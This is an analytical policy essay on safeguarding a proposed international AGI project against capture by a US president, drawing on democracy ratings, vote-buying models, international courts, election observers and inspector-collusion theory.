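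António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, said Europe could not accept the threat of interference in its politics. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, called parts of the US National Security Strategy unacceptable. *Europeans can't let Trump define what it means to be European*, from the think tank ECFR, accused Washington of openly backing its ideological favourites. In GMF's *The Trump Administration's National Security Strategy*, Martin Quencez expected French leaders to read the strategy as a call to help President Macron's opponents. *Trump's New National Security Strategy Is a Nightmare for EU Mainstream*, in Hungarian Conservative, a magazine sympathetic to those parties, similarly described it as political encouragement.

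According to FPRI (2025), an American foreign policy institute, the administration reasons, however, that governments that censor dissent and ignore millions of voters lose the public support they need to pay for defence. On this view, Washington is strengthening its allies' democracies. A party is also not a threat to democracy just because an American president likes it, and some of these parties might resent American control of AI as much as their rivals do.

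The strategy is good evidence that an American government may want like-minded parties to win abroad, but not that it can make them win. In November 2025 Trump gave Hungary a one-year exemption from American sanctions on Russian oil and gas, and he later endorsed Orbán, who lost heavily. Hostility to Trump probably hurt the main conservative parties in the 2025 Canadian and Australian elections. Open support from Washington can hurt a candidate, though quieter help, through money or social media, might work better. Only three of the eight proposed partners (Britain, Germany and the Netherlands) are in Europe.

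### How democratic are the nine proposed members?

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg publishes the most detailed annual ratings of democracy, based largely on the judgements of thousands of country experts. Its liberal democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with civil liberties and checks on the executive. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, give these scores for 2025:

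| Proposed founding member | Rank among 179 countries | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12 | 0.79 |
| New Zealand | 14 | 0.79 |
| Germany | 15 | 0.78 |
| Netherlands | 18 | 0.77 |
| South Korea | 22 | 0.74 |
| Canada | 23 | 0.74 |
| Japan | 24 | 0.73 |
| Britain | 30 | 0.69 |
| United States | 51 | 0.57 |

The American score was 0.75 a year earlier. Nord and colleagues no longer class the United States as a liberal democracy, mainly because Congress, the courts and the media constrained the president less. They list Britain for the first time among the countries moving towards autocracy. South Korea was on that list a year ago and is now close to qualifying as a recovering democracy.

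In a commentary printed with the report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators say they trust the data but consider some of the conclusions overstated, because of arbitrary cut-offs between types of government and too little attention to uncertainty. They note that 175 of the 179 countries had no statistically significant change in their liberal democracy score between 2024 and 2025. But they agree with the report about the United States, and call its fall the largest in a single year in American history. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng suggest that experts may have become gloomier about democracy in general, since more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, show little worldwide decline.

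Each score is uncertain by about 0.05, so the order of the eight partners means little. The gap between the United States and most of them is more meaningful.

The ratings give some support to MacAskill's argument about the median leader, since the median score among the nine is 0.74, well above the American score. A board with equal votes would therefore mostly represent governments that are more democratic than Washington's. Seven of the nine are not on V-Dem's list of declining democracies, and Britain's place on it is weak evidence that its prime minister wants to be a dictator.

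The European record is less encouraging. Most EU leaders, including the median one, were committed democrats throughout the Hungarian case. They failed because the rules required far more than half of them to agree, and because many did not think the matter was worth a confrontation. South Korea raises a different problem. It is the median country in the table, yet its president, Yoon, had sent soldiers into parliament only a year before these ratings.

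Leaders may also turn illiberal together. Hungary and Poland protected each other, and the American strategy aims to help sympathetic parties in several countries at once. Either kind of support could make a group of illiberal members more likely than if each country changed independently.

### Who would suspend a backsliding member?

A treaty could let the other members suspend a government that had abandoned democracy. Forethought's draft has no such clause for founding members. It does make enforcement of the project's rules a major decision, which requires two thirds of the votes, but the other members could never reach that threshold if the United States, which holds 52 percent, voted against them.

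The United States might even be able to suspend a partner on its own. If companies, which cannot vote, bought the whole 23 percent set aside for later investors, the remaining shares would carry 77 votes, of which the United States would hold 52, or 67.5 percent. A suspension clause that relied on the draft's two-thirds rule would then give the other members no protection against the United States, which could block any vote to suspend it. Also requiring the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, as MacAskill's main proposal does for major decisions, would fix this flaw.

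The United States has used such powers against governments that opposed it. In January 1962 it persuaded the Organization of American States to exclude Cuba, on the grounds that Marxism-Leninism was incompatible with the inter-American system. The motion received exactly the 14 votes it needed, including one from Haiti, a dictatorship, after American officials agreed to resume aid for an airport. Cuba was also a dictatorship, as were several of the governments that voted to exclude it. In 1986 the United States withdrew its defence guarantee from New Zealand, a healthy democracy.

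An American government that wanted to suspend a foreign critic from an AI board would already have an accusation to use. When Germany's domestic intelligence service classified the Alternative for Germany party as extremist in May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called it "tyranny in disguise". Washington could cite the same decision as a reason to suspend Germany.

Politicians go easy on their friends even without American involvement. Fidesz belonged to the European People's Party, the largest group in the European Parliament, until 2021. Klára Dobrev, a Hungarian Social Democrat, accuses that group of looking away for more than ten years, according to tportal's *Mađarska mijenja zakone i vraća europski novac*. Magyar's party now belongs to the same group, which wants to close the Hungarian case, while Social Democrats and Greens want more reforms first. Parliament may vote this month,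 and closing the case requires two thirds of the votes.

Orbán's allies say the EU is ignoring abuses by the new government. Origo, an outlet sympathetic to Fidesz, points out in *Brüsszel megdicsérte a Tisza-kormányt az LMBTQ-jogok kiterjesztése miatt* (2026) that a constitutional amendment ended the terms of four constitutional judges, including the court's president, in September. Magyar's supporters reply that Orbán had filled the court with loyalists. An outsider could reasonably see the amendment as repairing the court or as capturing it again, and a suspension clause would require somebody to decide which it was.

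An automatic rule based on a democracy index would avoid a vote, but on V-Dem's figures the first founding member to lose its seat would be the United States, which would never sign such a treaty. Letting judges decide is more promising. From 2021 the EU's Court of Justice fined Poland up to €1 million a day for ignoring an order about a disciplinary body for judges, and Poland abolished the body the following year. No other government had to vote for the fines, so Hungary could not block them. But the EU could deduct the fines from Poland's funding, and a court for the AI project would have no similar leverage over the United States.

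Judges would also need a narrow definition of backsliding. They could quickly recognise an attempt to close parliament by force, cancel an election or defy a final court ruling. A clause limited to these acts would have covered Yoon. If the judges had frozen his vote and his access to the kill switches within a day, it would have protected the project for the rest of his time in power. It would have missed most of what Orbán did, since he usually changed the law before using it. A broader clause would cover leaders like Orbán but would give Washington more ways to accuse its critics.

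The treaty could make it less useful to suspend opponents by never lowering the number of votes needed for approval. Suppose approval takes six of the nine founders, and Britain, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands block an American request. If Washington then gets Germany and the Netherlands suspended and the rule becomes two thirds of the remaining seven, the request's five supporters win. If approval still takes six votes, they lose, and Washington gains nothing from the suspensions. The drawback is that after two justified suspensions, any two of the remaining seven members could block every major decision.

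## How many partners must be won over, and at what price?

Under MacAskill's rule that six of the nine founding members must agree to a major decision, a president who wanted the project to approve misuse would have to win over five of the eight allies. The rule that two thirds of all votes must also be in favour could raise this number to eight, depending on who holds votes. The draft treaty has only the two-thirds rule, which could then also lower the number to zero.

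### Counting the votes

Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project* proposes giving the United States 52 percent of the equity and the eight allies 15 percent between them. A footnote assumes that the United States would not agree to less influence than this.

If all the equity in the project carried votes, the United States and five allies with equal shares would have about 61 percent, short of the two thirds needed for a major decision. Seven allies would bring the total to 65 percent, and all eight to exactly 67, so any one ally could block a major decision unless a country outside the group voted yes. But the United States needs only about 14.7 points beyond its own, and one rich country that had bought 15 percent of the equity could supply them all without any of the allies.

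However, shares owned by companies would carry no votes, and unsold shares presumably would not either. The project would sell the 23 percent meant for later investors in stages, so the United States could start with 67.5 percent of the votes. It is unclear whether the countries in good standing could vote with the 10 percent they receive free. Forethought weights votes by equity, which would give these countries a vote. But it gives board seats only to countries with more than 1 percent of the investment, and these countries would have invested nothing.

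The table gives the number of allies the United States would need to reach two thirds of the votes if no other country supported it.

| Whose shares carry votes | American share of the votes | Allies needed |
|---|---|---|
| Founders, countries in good standing, and buyers (all of them countries) | 52% | 8 |
| Founders and buyers (all of them countries) | 57.8% | 5 |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 67.5% | 0 |
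| Founders only | 77.6% | 0 |

MacAskill's main proposal would still require five allies in the last two cases because of its count of founding members. Under the draft treaty, the United States could make major decisions alone from the day the project opened, including changes to the treaty.

The 1 percent rule could also remove some allies from the board. If the founders divided their 15 percent in proportion to GDP, New Zealand would fall below the limit, and so probably would the Netherlands, even though it makes chipmaking machines. Intelsat's permanent treaty (reproduced by JAXA, Japan's space agency) dealt with this by letting small shareholders combine their shares and appoint a governor together.

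### Who decides what counts as major?

The draft treaty lists nine kinds of major decision. Besides those already mentioned, they include releasing a model's weights, handing intellectual property to a company and enforcing the project's rules. If there is doubt about when AI has become AGI, an expert committee decides. But the treaty assigns nobody to decide whether a particular request is on the list.

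Suppose the founders approve a model for general use in the spring, and in the autumn the White House wants to give it to the federal police with new instructions. The allies might call this a new deployment, which is a major decision. American officials might call it routine use of an approved model. If the board settled the argument by an ordinary vote, the United States would win with its 52 percent. The allocation of computing power is not on the list of major decisions, so an American majority could assign chips to a domestic surveillance programme without any ally's support.

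The veto held by the permanent members of the UN Security Council does not apply to procedural matters, so in 1945 they agreed that they could also veto the decision on whether a matter was procedural. In May 1948 the Soviet Union used this "double veto" against a proposal for a subcommittee to hear evidence on the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia. It first vetoed treating the proposal as procedural, and then vetoed the proposal itself.

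An AI treaty could let any two founding members declare a request major. Washington would then have to win over seven of the eight allies to keep a request from being declared major. Members might abuse this right to delay ordinary business, but the harm would be modest, because the request would still pass if five allies supported it.

### When allies fail together

Suppose each of the eight allies has a 20 percent chance of going along with a particular misuse, and they decide independently. The chance that five or more go along is then about 1 percent.

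Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a common shock, such as a war or a threat of tariffs against all eight, that raises each ally's chance of going along to 80 percent. To keep the average at 20 percent, the chance in normal times must be 13.3 percent. The chance that five or more go along still rises to about 9.6 percent. Nearly all of this comes from the shock, because five or more allies go along 94 percent of the time when it happens.

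Adding more allies would not help. With 16 allies, ten of whom must agree, the chance of approval falls to about 0.025 percent if they decide independently. With the common shock, it is 9.7 percent, slightly higher than with eight allies.

It helps more to choose allies that are vulnerable to different shocks. The last column of the table replaces the common shock with two separate ones, perhaps a crisis in Asia and a crisis in Europe. Each has a 10 percent chance and affects only four of the allies. The average for each ally is still 20 percent.

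| Allies that must go along | Independent decisions | One common shock | Two regional shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| 6 | 0.12% | 8.0% | 1.5% |
| 7 | 0.008% | 5.0% | 0.6% |
| 8 | 0.0003% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

If any one ally could stop the project, all eight would have to approve it. Approval is then about one-sixth as likely as under a rule requiring five allies when there is one common shock, and about one-thirtieth as likely when there are two regional shocks. A strict rule is therefore more useful when the allies differ.

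These probabilities are invented, and the real ones could be better or worse. A common threat can also unite allies in refusing, as Trump's demand for Greenland did. But the table may be too optimistic because it treats the timing of the request as random, when a president could wait for an emergency. During the common shock, the chance of approval is 94 percent if five allies must agree and 17 percent if all eight must.

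The proposed members face only partly different pressures. A war over Taiwan would put the most pressure on Japan, South Korea and Australia, and a Russian attack would put the most on Germany, the Netherlands and Britain. But American tariffs hit all eight in 2025.

### How to win a vote for nothing

A president could also try to buy the votes. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2000) showed that bribing a committee can cost nothing, even though it would seem to cost more than bribing one person.

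In Dal Bó's example, three neighbours own a green space together. A developer offers a very low price for it and plans to cover it with houses. The sale would leave each neighbour worse off by, say, 100. They decide by majority vote, so without interference they would all vote no. Before the vote, the developer promises to pay each neighbour 101 for a yes vote if it is pivotal, meaning that exactly one other neighbour also votes yes, and nothing otherwise.

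Each neighbour can then compare voting no with voting yes.

| What the other two do | Result of voting no | Result of voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both vote no | 0 | 0 |
| One votes yes | 0 | +1 |
| Both vote yes | −100 | −100 |

If the other two neighbours vote the same way, this neighbour's vote doesn't change the outcome. If they split, a yes vote passes the sale, and the promised 101 more than covers the loss of 100. Voting yes is therefore never worse than voting no and is sometimes better, so all three neighbours vote yes. The sale would have passed without any one of them, so no vote was pivotal, the developer owes nothing, and each neighbour loses 100.

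The neighbours would all prefer to vote no together, and might agree to do so. The developer can defeat such an agreement by adding a tiny payment for yes votes that do not decide the outcome. Each neighbour then does better by voting yes, whatever the others do, and so has a reason to break the agreement.

The method works for a committee of any size under any voting rule short of unanimity, as long as the buyer makes the promise to more members than the rule requires. Under MacAskill's rule, a president would make it to at least six allies. A diplomat could politely tell each government that the vote was already won, but that Washington would be especially grateful for its vote if the result turned out to be close. The method fails under unanimity because every yes vote is pivotal, so the buyer has to compensate everyone.

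The voters also have to believe that the buyer could pay if a vote turned out to be pivotal. Dal Bó found that when all the neighbours know about all the offers, a developer whose profit is large enough to compensate two of them can win for almost nothing. Looking rich therefore saves a buyer money, an advantage the United States has over most other buyers.

One of Dal Bó's remedies is to let the committee switch to unanimity after it has heard the offers. To stop the switch, the developer must fully compensate one neighbour if all three have to support it, two if two have to, and all three if any one can force it. Dal Bó warns that this last version gives every member a veto and would make most real committees ineffective. An AI treaty might compromise by letting any two allies demand unanimity on a particular request, in which case Washington would need to win over seven allies.

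### What simpler offers would cost

A promise that depends on how everyone else votes may be too complicated or too strange to make. A president might only be able to tell each ally what it will get for voting yes. If limited to such offers, Dal Bó's developer has to compensate two of the three neighbours in full, at a cost of 200, when everyone knows how much each neighbour would lose.

Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024) showed in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* that the price can be much lower when members are unsure of one another's views. In their example, a proposal needs two of three votes. If it passes, each member loses an amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, and only that member knows the amount. The buyer wants to be certain of winning, even if the members settle on the stable voting pattern that makes the proposal least likely to pass.

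If the buyer approaches only two members, the buyer needs both votes. A member who would lose almost 1 will refuse anything less, so the buyer has to offer each member 1, for a total of 2.

If the buyer approaches all three, a yes vote matters only when exactly one of the others also votes yes. Suppose each member votes yes if their loss is below some cutoff, v. The chance that exactly one of the other two votes yes is 2v(1 − v), so a member whose loss is exactly v has an expected loss from voting yes of v × 2v(1 − v). This expected loss is highest when v is two thirds, at 8/27, or about 0.30. If the buyer offers each member slightly more than that, no cutoff is stable and everyone votes yes. The three bribes total just over 8/9. Bribing all three members costs less than half as much as bribing two, because each member is less likely to be decisive.

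For a committee of n members in which m must vote yes, Louis-Sidois and Musolff give the price as n × C(n − 1, m − 1) × (m/n)^m × (1 − m/n)^(n − m), where C(n − 1, m − 1) is the number of ways to choose m − 1 members from n − 1. Measured in units of the largest loss that any one ally could suffer, the total price for the eight allies is 1.41 when five must agree, 1.87 when six must and 2.75 when seven must. With five required, each ally would get about 0.18. Unanimity needs a separate calculation. Every vote is then decisive, so the buyer must offer each ally 1, and the total price rises to 8.

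*lit review of some international organisations* explains that a higher threshold makes decisions harder to reach but means fewer states can be outvoted. Under unanimity, a single ally could hold up an urgent safety fix to win something unrelated, much as Hungary held up a loan to Ukraine. The treaty could limit this by requiring unanimity only to approve a few dangerous actions, such as changing the AI to obey one person above the law.

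In the model, a buyer also approaches more members than the rule requires. Under MacAskill's rule, the cheapest plan would involve at least seven of the eight allies across a wide range of assumptions about their losses. This fits the evidence that Security Council members received extra aid even when Washington did not need their votes.

The buyer has to make these offers openly. If they are private, members suspect that the buyer has approached only as many people as necessary, so each assumes their own vote is decisive and demands full compensation. The price of five allies out of eight would then be 5. An earlier paper, *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2019), illustrates this with Jimmy Hoffa, an American union leader who went free after a trial in 1962. According to a former associate, Hoffa tried to reach as many jurors as possible, offered them little and barely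 hid it. One juror settled for a promise of help getting promoted. The story fits the model, but a single trial can't confirm it.

Threats are cheaper still, because a buyer who threatens to punish anyone who votes no pays nothing if everyone votes yes. The price of 1.41 then measures how much punishment the buyer must be able to impose. A president who can raise tariffs on all eight allies may already be able to impose that much.

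### Would a larger or more diverse board cost more?

Under the formula, doubling the board from eight allies to 16, and the votes required from five to ten, would raise the price by only 44 percent, from 1.41 to 2.03. If the project admitted a ninth ally and still required only five votes, the price would fall to 1.30. New members therefore weaken the check unless the number of votes required also rises.

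The 2019 paper by Louis-Sidois and Musolff finds that a committee's diversity can help or hurt the buyer. In these models, a committee is diverse when its members' losses vary widely and are hard to predict. Diversity helps the buyer because members who cannot predict one another find it harder to settle on a pattern of refusals. But a diverse committee is also more likely to include someone who would lose a great deal. Under a demanding majority rule, the buyer may need that person's vote, so diversity raises the price. Requiring five votes out of eight is demanding enough for this to hold, provided that the wider spread leaves the middle member's loss unchanged.

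This result assumes that members with the same views respond to the same offer in the same way. Louis-Sidois and Musolff give an example in which everyone knows that each of three members would lose exactly 0.5. If the members all behave alike, the buyer can win for 0.75, less than the 8/9 for the unpredictable committee. But if one can accept while the other two refuse, the buyer has to pay 1. A close-knit group that divides up roles well might therefore be harder to buy than a diverse one. The better reason to want different kinds of allies is that a single crisis is less likely to affect them all.

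### Do governments behave like these voters?

In the basic models, members care about the result and the payment but not about how they voted. Ministers do care how they vote, because helping a president evade American law could lose them support in parliament or expose their officials to prosecution. Dal Bó adds a fixed personal loss for every yes vote. The developer then has to compensate members for that loss even when their votes are not pivotal, and can no longer win without paying.

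Public opposition can raise the price sharply. Suppose voting yes harms each ally's leaders half as much as the largest loss they could suffer from the decision itself. Adding this to the model of Louis-Sidois and Musolff raises the price for five out of eight from 1.41 to about 5, and the cheapest plan is then to approach six allies. Public opposition may be one reason the United States could not win over the undecided members of the Security Council in 2003. But voters can punish a decision only if they learn of it, and Churchill gave Britain's consent in 1945 without telling most of his cabinet.

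Allied governments also deal with Washington year after year. Dal Bó assumes that the buyer keeps promises in order to be believed next time, and a president has the same reason to keep them in ordinary politics. But a vote that helps the president seize power might be the last one that matters, and afterwards the president would have much less need for the allies' trust. The allies should therefore put little faith in a promise of later payment, so the president would have to rely on advance payments and threats.

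The models also assume that every member understands the harm. Allied ministers might sincerely disagree about whether a request was misuse, especially if the project's own staff told them it was safe. Washington could win over such a minister without offering anything in return.

### Should the allies vote in secret?

If Washington could not tell how each ally had voted, it could only reward or punish allies based on the result. An ally's vote would affect its reward only if it decided the outcome, so the reward would have to match the ally's full loss. In the Louis-Sidois and Musolff model, this raises the price of winning over five of eight allies from 1.41 to 5. Publishing only the number of yes votes protects nearly as well as publishing only the result. In a committee of seven that needs four votes, the price is 4 when only the result is public, 3.86 when the tally is public and the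 buyer uses an elaborate set of payments, and about 1.18 when individual votes are public.

But secrecy also hides the votes from the allies' own citizens. Dal Bó compares the two effects in a committee of three. Suppose each member would lose 100 if a bad project passed, and another 10 if blamed for it. If votes are open, the developer can persuade all three to vote yes for about 30, because no single vote is decisive and each member needs compensation only for the blame. If votes are secret, the public blames the whole committee and the price is 220. If the loss from blame is 300 instead of 10, the price is 800 either way. Open voting then protects as well as secrecy does, and it also lets the public remove the members who gave in and keep the others.

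An AI project would be safer if its eight allied governments voted openly, or at least told their parliaments how they had voted. Dal Bó concludes that committees should vote in secret unless the public understands the issues and holds members strongly to account. That seems to favour secrecy here, because the public would know little about a classified request, but Dal Bó adds in a footnote that open voting is better if the buyer has a spy who can find out the votes anyway. American intelligence agencies would have a good chance of learning how the allies had voted, and some ministers would probably just tell them. A secret ballot would then hide the votes only from the allies' parliaments and citizens.

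The order of voting matters less. In the 2024 model, the price of winning over five out of eight allies would rise from 1.41 to 2 if they voted one after another.

### Should the allies vote as a bloc?

Forethought suggests that the allies form a coalition before they negotiate with Washington, which would give them more bargaining power and make them a more meaningful check. European countries did this in the Intelsat talks. The eight could continue the coalition inside the project by agreeing to vote together.

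An informal promise to do so would be weak, for the same reason that talking did not help the three neighbours. A binding agreement could be much stronger. In Dal Bó's version, the neighbours sign a contract under which anyone who votes yes pays a penalty to those who vote no. If each neighbour would lose 100 from the sale and the penalty is 1,000, the developer has to spend 2,200 to win. Dal Bó notes that the members must be able to afford the penalty and someone must be able to enforce it. Governments might use trade instead, for example by agreeing to deny their chipmaking equipment to any ally that broke the agreement.

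A bloc that is able to refuse can also demand more for its votes. Dal Bó's neighbours could set the penalty high enough to take the developer's entire profit for themselves. Similarly, eight allies that bargained well might approve an American misuse in return for a very good trade deal, which would not help the Americans targeted by the misuse.

The bloc's own voting rule therefore matters as much as its unity. If five of the eight could commit all of them to a yes vote, the president would still need only five allies. If all equity carries votes and the other countries vote no, the bloc would make things worse, because without it Washington would need all eight. If the bloc weighted its members' votes by GDP, Germany, Japan and Britain would have about 60 percent and could commit the other five to a yes vote. A safer rule would require all eight to vote no if any two objected. Washington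 would then have to win over seven, and on the earlier figures the price would almost double, from 1.41 to 2.75.

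## Are overseers harder to capture if they are independent of their governments?

A US president can bargain for an ally's vote because the ally's government also wants protection, trade and chips. An AI treaty could instead give some decisions to individuals, such as judges or inspectors who serve fixed terms and take no instructions from home. Washington would have less leverage over them. Such people already sit on international courts and monitor elections, and researchers have studied whom they favour.

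### Delegates and independent officials

Governments on the UN Security Council vote through ambassadors, whom they can instruct and replace. Chile moved its ambassador, Juan Gabriel Valdés, to Argentina within months of the Iraq debate in 2003, reportedly because he had angered the US government. Mexico dismissed Adolfo Aguilar Zínser that November, after he said that the United States treated Mexico as its back yard. Both men had spoken for governments that declined to support the war. Their successors could see that such a refusal may damage an ambassador's career even when the government itself is not punished for it.

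Judges of the European Court of Human Rights are much harder to replace. According to the court's *Composition of the Court*, each member state proposes three candidates, and the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe elects one for a single nine-year term. The judges hear cases as individuals and do not represent the country that proposed them. Only their fellow judges can remove them, by a two-thirds majority.

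On an AI board of this kind, Yoon could not have replaced a South Korean commissioner who disagreed with him during martial law. But voters could not remove a bad commissioner either. A government elected because its predecessor had deferred too much to Washington would have to wait years to replace the country's commissioner.

### Do judges favour their own countries?

The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, has 15 judges. The UN General Assembly and Security Council elect them to nine-year terms, and judges can run for re-election. If a country in a dispute has no national among the 15, it may pick an extra judge for that case.

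In *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, Posner and de Figueiredo (2005) statistically compared judges' votes with their ties to the two sides. Judges voted for their own country about 90 percent of the time. If nationality made no difference, the figure should be nearer half, because most disputes have a national judge on each side and usually only one side can win. Judges also favoured countries about as rich as their own. The evidence that they favoured countries with similar political systems was weaker, and it was weaker still for similar languages or religions.

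The results for similar countries matter more for an AI project than the 90 percent figure does. An American member of an oversight panel would probably side with the United States but would have only one vote, and the other members would come from eight rich democracies that resemble the United States. Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, estimated each judge's position from divided votes up to January 2023 and compared it with the position of the judge's home country in the General Assembly. The judges split along much the same lines as their countries. This could happen without any instructions from their governments, because the judges may have grown up with the same views as their countries' diplomats.

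The European Court of Human Rights has a better record. Voeten (2008), in *The Impartiality of International Judges*, examined its judges' dissents and found no evidence that they systematically favoured countries for cultural or geopolitical reasons. He found some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to side with their own government when it was a party. But judges from formerly communist countries were more likely than others to rule against their own governments, perhaps because they wanted to put right a kind of injustice they knew well. The judges differed most over how far the court should defer to governments.

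The two courts hear different kinds of cases, which may explain part of the contrast. The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states, while most cases in Strasbourg are complaints by individuals against a government. A Dutch judge in Strasbourg seldom has to choose between the Netherlands' friends and its rivals. A Dutch AI inspector would be judging the country that protects the Netherlands, so the Strasbourg results may be too optimistic a guide to how the inspector would behave.

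### What happened when judges could no longer be reappointed

Until 2010, judges in Strasbourg served renewable six-year terms. A judge always sits on cases against the country that nominated them, so judges who wanted another term had to rule on cases against the government that would decide whether to renominate them. A reform replaced the renewable terms with a single nine-year term, and it applied at once to judges already on the court.

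The reform gave researchers an unusually good test because it changed the incentives of sitting judges, so any change in their behaviour could not be due to governments choosing different people. These judges' tendency to favour the countries that had nominated them fell significantly.

Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy (2023), in *Judicial independence and impartiality*, read the separate opinions that judges attach to rulings. After the reform, judges wrote more of these opinions, with more criticising the judge's own country and fewer defending it. Judges on single terms were also more likely to call a violation systemic and to explain how their country should correct it. Separate opinions are good evidence because they are voluntary and show a judge's reasons.

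The EU's Court of Justice has kept renewable six-year terms, but it tries to protect its judges by having them vote in secret and issue a single judgment without dissents. Hermansen and Naurin nevertheless found in *Shaping the bench* that governments considered a judge's ideology when deciding on reappointment, and that secret voting did not keep judges from losing their posts over it. Governments also considered how influential a judge had been. This is the best argument for renewable terms, since a judge or inspector who cannot be reappointed has less reason to work hard.

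Limiting overseers to a single term does not stop governments from choosing people who are sympathetic to them. Voeten's *The Politics of International Judicial Appointments* found that the Strasbourg judges differ in how readily they rule against states, and that neither their legal cultures nor their countries' human rights records explain the difference. Governments that favoured European integration tended to appoint more assertive judges. A government that wanted to avoid friction with Washington could likewise nominate someone who already believes that allies should trust each other.

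Limiting judges to a single term does not remove every reward for loyalty. Stiansen pointed out in *Institutional Reform and Judicial Behaviour in the European Court of Human Rights* that a government can find a loyal judge another good job.

### Election observers and the people who send them

Election observers have even less power than judges, since they can only publish an opinion. But many organisations observe the same elections, so we can see whether the sponsor affects the verdict. Observers now attend 80 to 85 percent of elections outside established democracies, according to *The Good, the Bad*, an International IDEA paper.

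Most of the evidence comes from Judith Kelley. In *D-Minus Elections* (2009), she asked why monitors sometimes endorse very flawed elections, even though their influence depends on their credibility. She found that they did so partly to protect the interests of the governments that belonged to or funded their organisation. They were also more forgiving when the country seemed to be making progress or when the cheating was subtle. Violence before an election made them more lenient too, apparently because they feared that a harsh verdict would make it worse.

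In *Election Observers and Their Biases*, Kelley (2010) found that intergovernmental organisations were generally more lenient election monitors than private groups, and that those with the least democratic members were the most lenient. Earlier complaints about biased monitors had rested on anecdotes, so Kelley used a global dataset as well as case studies.

Democratic sponsors also interfere when they have something at stake. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Election Monitoring* recounts that after Kenya's 2007 election, an American monitoring group wanted to release an independent estimate of the result but ran into trouble with the US embassy, which did not like the figures. If the United States paid most of the costs of an AI inspectorate, American officials could apply the same kind of pressure.

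But sponsors' interests do not fully explain observers' leniency. Dodsworth's *Double standards* found that from 1991 to 2012 Western observers were less likely to allege significant fraud in sub-Saharan African elections than in elections of the same quality elsewhere, even after controlling for Western countries' strategic interests. Before 2002 this was partly because observers gave credit for improvement, but the difference in later years is much harder to explain. AI inspectors might be similarly lenient with a project that broke its rules badly one year and somewhat less badly the next.

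Assessments of Azerbaijan's presidential election of October 2013 differed sharply depending on who observed it. Visiting delegations from the European Parliament and the Parliamentary Assembly, some of whose members Azerbaijan was then cultivating, called the process around election day free, fair and transparent. The election office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) rated the count bad or very bad in 58 percent of the polling stations where it watched. The politicians had come for a few days, while the OSCE office had specialists in the country for weeks, following a written method. Its professional staff were critical even though the OSCE's member states, which sponsor their work, include autocracies such as Azerbaijan and Russia.

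Autocracies have responded by sending their own observers. In November 2004, a mission from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a Russian-led group of former Soviet countries, approved Ukraine's presidential run-off. The OSCE condemned the vote, and Ukraine's Supreme Court annulled the result for fraud. *Zombies Ahead*, by Bush, Cottiero and Prather, calls such low-quality missions "zombie monitors" and reports that their number has kept growing while the number of serious organisations has levelled off. It argues that zombie monitors are more likely to be hosted by countries with ties to the autocracies that promote them, or by members of authoritarian regional organisations.

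The sponsor's identity therefore predicts a good deal about how strict observers will be, but the prediction for the AI partners is mixed. They are democracies, and observers from organisations of democracies tend to be stricter, but they are also friends of the country under inspection, and sponsors tend to protect their friends. The zombie missions also suggest that an American government unhappy with its inspectors might invite more lenient ones and publish their approval. A treaty could prevent confusion by naming the only body whose certificate counts.

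### Why two inspectors may be harder to corrupt than one

The economist Jean Tirole set out the basic theory of corrupt supervision in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). In his model, a principal hires a supervisor to find out what an agent is doing. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence, which they can hide but cannot forge. If the evidence would hurt the agent, the agent will pay the supervisor to report finding nothing. The principal cannot tell a bribed supervisor from one who found nothing.

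Suppose that hiding the evidence is worth 100 to the agent, and that a secret payment loses a quarter of its value because the supervisor has to disguise it. The supervisor then gets at most 75 for keeping quiet, and the principal can defeat the bribe by paying slightly more than 75 for the evidence. Anything that makes secret payments harder reduces the reward the principal has to offer. Some institutions do offer such rewards. For example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects in large cases.

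An AI project fits this model imperfectly. The American government would be the agent, an inspector would be the supervisor, and the people the treaty was meant to protect would be the principal. Those people could not easily pay anyone, so a partner government would have to act for them, and the American government could win over that partner too.

Adding a second supervisor can make it easier to keep supervisors honest. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) showed that splitting regulatory tasks among several officials can protect against capture, even when none of them is assumed to be honest, because each official has incomplete information.

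Suppose one inspector examines the project's training logs, another examines its code, and the first finds evidence of a hidden loyalty. If the second has found nothing, the first inspector's silence is worth 100 to the officials responsible, because it keeps the loyalty secret. If the second is about to report something too, that silence is worth only 20. The first inspector does not know which is the case. The officials would accept a demand for 20 either way, but they might reject a demand for 100 and could then expose the inspector for making it. A cautious inspector therefore asks for 20, and a reward of slightly more than 20 is enough to get the evidence reported. A single inspector who examined both the logs and the code would know that silence was worth 100, and would need a reward of that size.

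This works only if the inspectors avoid demands that might be refused, and Laffont and Martimort's result depends on that condition. In the example, an inspector who did not mind a refusal would do better to demand 100 whenever the chance that the other inspector had found nothing was more than one in five. Officials plotting a coup could hardly report the inspector to the police, so a refused demand might carry little risk.

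The protection also disappears if the two inspectors share their findings and bargain jointly. But honest inspectors need to share findings, since a strange log entry may make sense only alongside a change in the code. They could do so with less risk if each sent their findings to a third body first.

Another method is to repeat some inspections without telling the first inspector which ones. If an inspector is offered a bribe of 100 to hide evidence, and there is a one in four chance that a second team will inspect the same system and find that evidence, a penalty of more than 400 makes the expected loss larger than the bribe. The second team does not have to be more honest than the first, as long as neither knows when the other is working.

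### Appointing and protecting the inspectors

Parliaments could choose the inspectors, so that no prime minister could give the job to a friend. The election of judges to the European Court of Human Rights shows that this helps only if the parliament has a real choice. Each government draws up a list of three candidates, a panel of experts advises on whether they are qualified, and the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly elects one. *Issues relating to judges of the European Court of Human Rights* (Council of Europe, 2024) reports that people who had considered applying described some national procedures as politicised or opaque. Azerbaijan also courted members of the Assembly and paid at least one of them.

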